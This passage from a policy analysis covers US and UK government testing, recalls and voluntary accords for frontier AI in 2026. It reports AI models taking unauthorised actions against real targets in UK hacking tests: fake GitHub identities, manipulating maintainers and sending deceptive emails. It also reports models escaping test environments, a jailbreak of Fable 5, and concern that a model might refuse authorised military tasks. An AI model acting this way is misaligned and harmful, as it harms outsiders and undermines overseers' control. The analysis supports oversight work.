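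The third, the Defense Production Act of 1950, needed more attention because President Biden had relied on it to require AI testing in a 2023 order, which Trump later revoked. The Act was meant to let the government obtain what it needs for national defence in an emergency. One part lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other orders, and another offers loans and grants for producing critical materials. A third part lets officials collect information from companies, for example by inspecting their books for weak points in military supply chains. Ball and Frazier argue that none of these parts covers forcing a developer to hand over a model with little direct connection to a particular defence effort.

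The analysis seems right about the few laws it discusses, but it leaves out export controls, which the government used against Anthropic about a month later. Even if officials cannot order a test, they may have other ways to penalize a company for refusing one.

Ball and Frazier expected developers to agree to two or three weeks of testing anyway, because no company wants news reports that it skipped a federal test shortly before a wave of cyberattacks. They imagined a model with strong hacking abilities coming out days before the November elections, when politicians could blame it for a disputed result. A short review by CAISI, they argued, would protect the developer from such accusations and be the arrangement "most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table".

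The public would benefit if the government acted on the results. Under Ball and Frazier's plan, CAISI would warn CISA about a dangerous model, and CISA's director would decide whether a serious incident was likely to happen imminently. If so, the director could use an emergency fund to help local governments and businesses find and fix weaknesses before the launch. Developers would cooperate only if CISA kept what it learned about their models confidential.

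The reasons Ball and Frazier predict companies will have for joining apply to careless developers at least as much as to careful ones, since a careless developer is more likely to need protection from blame. If the prediction is correct, the result will probably be pooling, in which both kinds of developer join and taking part doesn't reveal which ones are careful.

If the president lacks the power to create a compulsory scheme, the threat of one also has to come mainly from Congress. Congress had at least one such proposal before it. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley calling for his bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI.

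### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by its deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day the White House presented it to staff from several AI companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Companies had been able to suggest changes to a draft. But at the meeting nobody could scan or photograph the final text, and participants were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

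People who attended described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. One source later summarised the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

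Losing the use of a new model for a month would hurt a careful developer about as much as a careless one, so agreeing to that term would not show which kind a developer is. Agreeing to a review of a nearly finished model might, because a serious finding would delay a planned launch. But a review that late would also leave the developer less time to retrain the model, and the developer would be tempted to add a filter and hope that it held.

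The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can therefore avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, but nobody can then recall the model if it proves dangerous. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The administration was considering whether to add open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

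Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that the text involved national security and was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". This distinction seems right. If the hacking tests were published, developers could train their models to score well on them, or badly enough to avoid a review, but knowing who conducts the review and how long it takes would not help them do so.

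Secrecy also affects who can join. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation still did not know what the framework contained. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some of them might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. A small developer may therefore be absent from the programme only because nobody invited it.

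CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. Five days later, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, which had sued for them. Marcus considered the framework only "very partly" revealed. As of early December 2026, it still appears to be unpublished, so the best public account of it comes from anonymous people's recollections.

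### Who controls the American testers

The June order does not mention CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role.

Officials hired a new director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has run the centre since. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

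The centre has also stopped publishing its findings. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to stop, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish where possible, because its findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe products (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Both published evaluations he cited were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so even before the instruction the centre's most prominent recent reports were about foreign competitors rather than the American companies that had signed agreements with it.

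In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre. By November, when the centre had become CAISSI, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the White House's offices.

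Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought that this could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. Others feared that officials would alter or soften its findings to please the industry. Outsiders can hardly check whether this happens, because the centre no longer publishes reports that they could compare with a developer's own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against relying entirely on "institutional faith" in such decisions, but people need a good deal of that faith to trust a secret result from an office that reports to politicians.

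The arrangement could also discourage developers from taking part. A company that gives its model to an independent laboratory risks learning of a flaw. If the results go to the White House, the company also informs people who can restrict its exports or influence its contracts.

### What a government test can show

UK AISI has disclosed more. In July 2026 it ran hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and afterwards announced that the models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate people who maintain software there. They also sent deceptive emails.

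For this test, the institute deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off important safeguards against hacking. The result therefore shows what the models did without safeguards that would normally be on for customers. A full assessment would also test the models with the safeguards on, because testing without them measures the models' abilities but not whether the safeguards work.

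Mythos 5 took more than eight times as many unauthorised actions as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was not necessarily eight times as dangerous. The institute said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so one bad run could have produced many of them. A fair comparison would need the number of runs in which each model took unauthorised actions and its total number of runs.

Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June, so a test in July could not have informed the original decision to release it. The American order offers at most thirty days, which is not long for studying complicated attacks. Ball and Frazier cite an earlier British finding that a version of Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Testers need to repeat such exercises many times to learn how often a model succeeds, and they also need to examine unexpected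 behaviour. UK AISI's researchers still did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets.

These tests also covered only some risks. The British exercise in July was about hacking, and so is the classified American test. A good result on either would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The British result became public even though it embarrassed UK AISI, whose own experiment had led to attacks on strangers. This is some evidence that the institute can publish unwelcome findings. In the United States, the June order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to tell the public anything.

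Finally, it matters whether a bad result can delay a launch. Neither government's testers can order a delay, though the American government has shown that it can restrict a model by other means. Google gave UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, so the test could at best lead to fixes.

### "Tested", "passed" and "safe"

If Larkfield announces that the government has tested its new model, the statement is true as long as officials had some access to some version of it. It would be true whether they spent an afternoon or a month on the testing, and even if they found serious problems.

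Larkfield could say that the model passed only if somebody had set a standard in advance. American car safety works roughly this way. Government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards, according to the Associated Press. The threshold in the June order only determines which models are capable enough to need a review, not whether they pass it. Neither the order nor the reported parts of the framework sets a level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back, so for now no developer can accurately claim to have passed the American review.

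The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that this leaves outsiders guessing why the government treated a model as it did. If the government seems content with a model, people may suspect that the developer has friends in the White House or that the evaluators ignored a flaw. If it restricts a model, they may suspect a political grudge.

Even a model that had passed a clear and public standard might not be safe. Suppose testers try 300 times to make Larkfield's model help with an attack, and it refuses every time. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So 300 refusals are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. If attackers made a million similar attempts, as many as 10,000 could succeed. To lower that figure to ten, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts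 without a failure, and even then the estimate would hold only if real attackers used the same methods as the testers.

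## Government intervention in Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases in 2026

US government testers cannot delay a model's launch, but between February and July 2026 other officials used formal powers against Anthropic twice and asked OpenAI to hold back a model. They also reportedly began deciding which companies could use new models first.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use its model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans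 on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems, and stop it from working with other agencies and the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were inconsistent, since there would be no reason to compel the supply of a product that was too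 risky to buy.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

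Officials usually press AI developers to accept more safety measures, but the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on military uses of its models. Anthropic refused, and told the court that the full set of resulting restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company that cared little about the two limits would probably have given them up, so the refusal is better evidence of commitment to them than signing a pledge would be. But Anthropic may also have expected its refusal to win over customers and staff, and the refusal doesn't show that its models are safe in other ways.

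### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon issued separate designations under two laws, as the company explained in an appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But it was undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new model first. Michael also attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin took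 as direct evidence of retaliation.

The government argued that a contract dispute involved no protected speech. Lin rejected this, citing *Vullo*, the Supreme Court's decision about New York's pressure on insurers. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but did not allow it to punish Anthropic for its views across the government and the defence industry.

The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined on 8 April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's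 lawyer argued at the May hearing that a dissatisfied Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also found that the designation did not violate the Constitution, so two courts have now drawn opposite conclusions from much the same events.

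Lin and Katsas disagree mainly about how much evidence of bad intent the government needs. Lin looked for some sign that Anthropic would sabotage a model and found none. Katsas accepted that a developer with strong views might build them into its next model. His concern is plausible, because developers do train models to refuse certain requests, and a buyer's tests may miss some of the refusals. But the same reasoning could make almost any frontier developer a supply chain risk, because nearly all of them have published safety policies. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

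On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

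### The letter about Fable 5

Despite the lawsuits, Anthropic and the government kept working together on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and in April Amodei discussed further collaboration at the White House. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that it considered strong enough for general use. It gave only a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure access to Mythos 5 itself.

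At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the government that used export control powers to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no immediate way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the letter as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

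The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Reason, citing Axios, reported that the White House had acted on an urgent warning from Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its warning is harder to dismiss than one from a company that is only a competitor.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. According to the company, nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also said that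 no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its claims were specific enough for anyone with the demonstration to check, while the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Officials may have had classified information or worried about what a skilled attacker could do with a better version of the technique. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the recall was justified.

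The administration partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June but left Fable 5 blocked without explaining why, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). This sequence makes some sense on security grounds because, although Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, only selected organisations could use it, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public. By 30 June, 18 days after the letter, the government had lifted the controls on both. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes weeks of intense negotiations before the controls were lifted. These talks could have been about fixing the jailbreak or something else the government wanted from Anthropic.

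### The request about GPT-5.6

On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. The request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman said officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026).

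Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Its public statement described the government's role more mildly than Altman had, calling the companies partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Sending officials a list of customers gives them much less power than letting them approve each one. OpenAI may have been careful about how the arrangement looked, as CBS was with the family hour.

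OpenAI complied but said it did not want the process to become "the long-term default". It complained that the restriction kept its best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* also quotes the company calling compliance "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

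OpenAI released GPT 5.6 more widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as the government's decision, a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited the executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing, and said companies alone decided the timing and scope of their releases.

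### Who chooses the first users

Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which organisations got early access to their strongest models for cyber defence, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who could use the latest models. One source said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases through such programmes.

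That week the administration had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for the government and companies to find and fix software flaws. One of CNBC's sources said that under Gold Eagle, the White House would decide which companies got new models. A White House official again replied that the government did not approve releases and that companies' dealings with its experts were voluntary.

The two accounts may be compatible, because a government could leave the release date to the developer and still insist on approving the first users. Under the June order, the developer and the government choose trusted partners together, but the order does not explain what happens if they disagree. If the developer can go ahead anyway, the official's description is fair; otherwise, the government has a veto, at least over the early release.

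CNBC's sources were anonymous, and the White House official's statement was a general denial. The evidence that participation was voluntary would be much stronger if a developer had included a partner over the government's objection and faced no consequences.

### From threat to order to request

For Larkfield, the fictional developer, pressure began with an invitation and became harsher. The events of 2026 went almost the other way.

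| Date | Action | Type of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic a deadline | Explicit threat |
| 27 February to 4 March | Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off from government and defence work | Formal power |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Formal power |
| By 24 June | Two White House offices ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Private request |
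| July | Officials reportedly decide who gets new models first | Disputed |

Anthropic had to obey the June letter, so its compliance is no evidence of how safe or cooperative the company is. OpenAI's compliance would be more informative if the company had really been free to refuse.

The four factors that courts use to tell persuasion from coercion do not settle whether the government coerced OpenAI. Both Altman and OpenAI called the government's message a request, but nobody has published what the officials said. The phrase "approving access" sounds more like a condition than advice. As for authority, neither White House office licenses AI models, but the Commerce Department, which answers to the same president, had just forced a competitor's models off the market. Under *Bantam Books*, the two offices would not have needed powers of their own to coerce OpenAI.

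According to The Information, Altman told OpenAI staff that complying with the request was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. He evidently thought that refusing might delay the wide release more than a limited preview would. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI was waiting for officials to agree to a wider release, so it had good reason not to accuse them of coercion.

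The most important unknown is whether officials mentioned any adverse consequences. If one of them brought up Fable 5 on the phone, the request would closely resemble Maria Vullo's conversation with Lloyd's, but if they only explained how GPT-5.6 might help hackers, it would look like ordinary persuasion. The public evidence is consistent with coercion but does not establish it. A First Amendment claim would also depend on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

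It is also unknown whether officials rejected any of OpenAI's proposed customers, or what they learned during the 13 days. OpenAI might have chosen a limited release even without being asked, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

### Did Anthropic's treatment make refusal harder?

A developer deciding whether to comply has to guess what the government will do if it refuses. Suppose a ministry asks Larkfield, a developer, to hold back a model for two weeks, which would cost Larkfield $30 million. An order withdrawing the model would cost it $200 million. If Larkfield thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by 5 percentage points, the expected penalty is $10 million, and it refuses. Then it sees the ministry withdraw a competitor's model. Larkfield now thinks refusing would raise the chance by 25 points, making the expected penalty $50 million, so it agrees, even though the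 ministry's request may be just as polite as before.

There is some evidence that AI companies reasoned this way. According to PYMNTS, industry representatives told Politico in June that they were wary of pushing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. An adviser who works with frontier developers described them as "walking on eggshells". Earlier, trade associations had told Judge Lin that their members feared treatment like Anthropic's. These groups were asking for clearer rules or for a ruling in Anthropic's favour, so they had reason to stress their fear. But a company afraid even to ask about policy would probably also hesitate to refuse a request.

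OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 within two weeks of the Fable 5 letter, but the timing alone cannot prove that the letter caused the agreement. Both events may have had the same cause, since several developers were producing models with strong hacking abilities at about the same time, and all of these models alarmed officials. The June order had already encouraged companies to give the government and trusted partners early access. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful, because a serious attack using a new model would have damaged its reputation.

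Officials were also pressing Meta to submit its models in the same month, but it had still not signed a testing agreement by the end of June. The letter therefore did not immediately frighten every developer into complying.

The best evidence would be internal messages like NBC's memos in the family hour case. If they showed OpenAI's executives considering what had happened to Anthropic when deciding how to respond to the request, they would strongly support a connection. A record of OpenAI refusing a comparable request in May would also help.

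### The case for acting quickly

A government that discovers a dangerous flaw in a widely used model may have only days to act. If criminals can use the model to break into hospitals or power companies, they may do the damage before Congress holds a hearing, and withdrawing the model later would not recover stolen data. Wu's defence of governing by threat applies here, and a temporary restriction is easier to reverse than a successful attack.

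The restrictions were also fairly short, lasting 18 days for Anthropic's models and 13 for GPT-5.6. Even Anthropic said in its reply that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In British tests in July, Mythos 5 attacked real targets with its safeguards switched off. This gave officials more reason to worry about the model's abilities, but it does not show that the jailbreak reported in June was serious.

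Delays also weaken security, because defenders lose access to the same tools. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the administration's actions had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model in July that nearly matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that this was "how you lose the AI race". Restricting American models does little good if attackers can soon download something almost as capable, though it may still give defenders a few useful weeks.

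### Discretion and retaliation

Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, a blog post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argued that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and therefore endangers protected expression. When an official can restrict a model without publishing a standard or any evidence, outsiders can't easily tell whether the official acted because the model is dangerous or because the developer's chief executive gave an interview the official disliked.

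The Pentagon's measures are the strongest support for this criticism, although the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the designations. Lin found that officials had set out to make a public example of Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told her that the measures threatened to discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. If the people who understand the risks best become afraid to discuss them, the public loses information that testing programmes cannot easily replace.

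The evidence that the Fable 5 letter was retaliation is much weaker. Reason said it looked like payback, and the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation only a week before, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). But Amazon's warning could also explain the letter, and the government made its request to OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, less than two weeks later. Lin's ruling concerned the Pentagon dispute, so it does not settle the motive for the letter. Officials may have had a real security concern and still treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have treated a company they liked.

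Wide discretion also harms a government that acts in good faith. After the Pentagon dispute, many people were bound to suspect that a grudge had motivated the Fable 5 letter, and officials had published nothing that could persuade them otherwise.

Quick action does not require this much secrecy. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give the developer their technical evidence within a few days and convince a judge to extend the suspension beyond two weeks. They could show the judge classified evidence in private. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process", and Anthropic asked for one set out in law. Congress might take years to pass such a law, but once it was in force officials could use it within hours.

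### What cooperation was worth

Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for longer than most of its competitors. It signed an agreement with the American testing institute in 2024. Before launching Fable 5, it worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. The US government still restricted the model three days after the launch.

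Other developers could reasonably conclude that taking part in testing offers little protection. If the government may also restrict a developer that cooperates, the penalty for refusing is only the difference between the two risks:

penalty = (risk if it refuses − risk if it cooperates) × cost of the restriction.

Suppose Larkfield thinks it has a 30% chance of a $200 million restriction if it refuses the ministry's request and a 5% chance if it cooperates. Refusing then adds $50 million to its expected losses, so it is better off cooperating, even though delaying the launch costs $30 million. If the ministry starts restricting cooperative companies as well, and the risk for those that cooperate rises to 25%, refusing adds only $10 million and Larkfield refuses. Harsh treatment of a company that cooperates can therefore make other companies less willing to do so, even while it makes them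 more afraid.

The Pentagon dispute had a similar problem, since a threat gives a company little reason to comply if it expects punishment either way. In court, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of its contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting Hegseth's terms on 27 February would not have saved the company.

Cooperation may still have helped Anthropic, because officials who already knew its safeguards may have lifted the restrictions sooner than they would have for an unfamiliar company. The reported warning came from Amazon, not from the government's own tests, so the episode does not show that submitting a model for testing leads to punishment. OpenAI's experience was also mixed. It showed officials GPT-5.6 before launch and had to limit the release, but it avoided having to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

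## The September 2026 White House accord and later pledges

By September 2026 the Trump administration had temporarily taken Anthropic's models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold one back. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

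### Four layers of control

The accord fills one page, with a second for signatures. According to the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment. The controls must cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and keep the company's own models from breaking into other systems.
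2. An internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

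The second and third layers test whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, has a monitor that reads a random 5% of the sessions in which its models work unsupervised. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended, even though the monitor would miss about 19 of every 20 break-ins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, would also have auditors compare a company's practices with relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The accord sets no such standard and does not specify what the auditor may see.

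Each company also chooses its own auditor. In American public companies, a committee of independent directors hires the financial auditor, so that managers do not pick the people who check their work. The accord requires a suitable committee but does not give it the job of hiring the auditor.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, and the outside auditor's reports go to the directors. According to the text, the layers will also give customers and the public confidence, but these groups would have to rely on reports they had not read.

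The accord provides no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a broken promise as deception.

Lawsuits may put more pressure on the companies than the "morally binding" promise. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. An auditor's report showing that directors knew about a flaw and did not fix it could be damaging evidence in such a case. That risk gives a company good reason to fix what its auditor finds, but also a reason to ask the auditor narrow questions.

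### The summer before the signing

The promise about break-ins followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. An internal team with real power and a way to reach the directors might have helped, so the second and fourth layers address a known weakness.

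Several developers, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had also called for the industry to slow down, but nothing in the four layers limits the pace of development. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The midterm elections were five weeks away, but a new federal law looked unlikely because Trump opposed one and Congress was at an impasse. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technical advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, and that consensus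 was "elusive". In Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model, companies concede less when a law is unlikely, which fits an accord with no published results and no penalties.

It is unclear who pressed whom. Basu describes Trump as having extracted the accord from the companies. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then wrote the draft. A source told Semafor that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at the dinner, about a week before Gold (2026) published *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Both accounts could be partly true, since Trump may have used one company's draft to bring in the rest.

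If Zuckerberg did write the draft, Meta's signature shows little more than which promises Meta was comfortable making. Other signatories had more obvious reasons to please the president. Amodei signed four days after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and he and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. These facts don't prove why anyone signed, but a company that wanted only the president's goodwill would also have signed.

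### Microsoft, Amazon and the guest list

The signing followed a White House lunch with 31 guests, according to *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, Stan reports. *白宫AI闭门会，史上最贵一桌饭，马斯克、黄仁勋左右护法* (汤, 2026), a Chinese article on the seating plan, places Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, at the table and describes Apple as uninvited. The heads of the chipmakers Broadcom and Micron also attended, so some guests may not have been asked to sign.

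Microsoft and Amazon may have refused to sign the accord, or nobody may have asked them. They may also have wanted more time, since the accord seems to have gone from an idea to a signed text in about a week. Both had signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code, so they had no general objection to pledges. Their absence from the accord is poor evidence that they are less careful than the six companies that signed.

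### Does the accord displace a law?

The Cato Institute called the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

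Trump defended the accord by arguing that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them, but the accord's third layer depends on outsiders doing so. Speed is a better argument for self-regulation. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they could respond to a new kind of break-in within weeks. However, the accord gives no one outside the industry a say in those standards.

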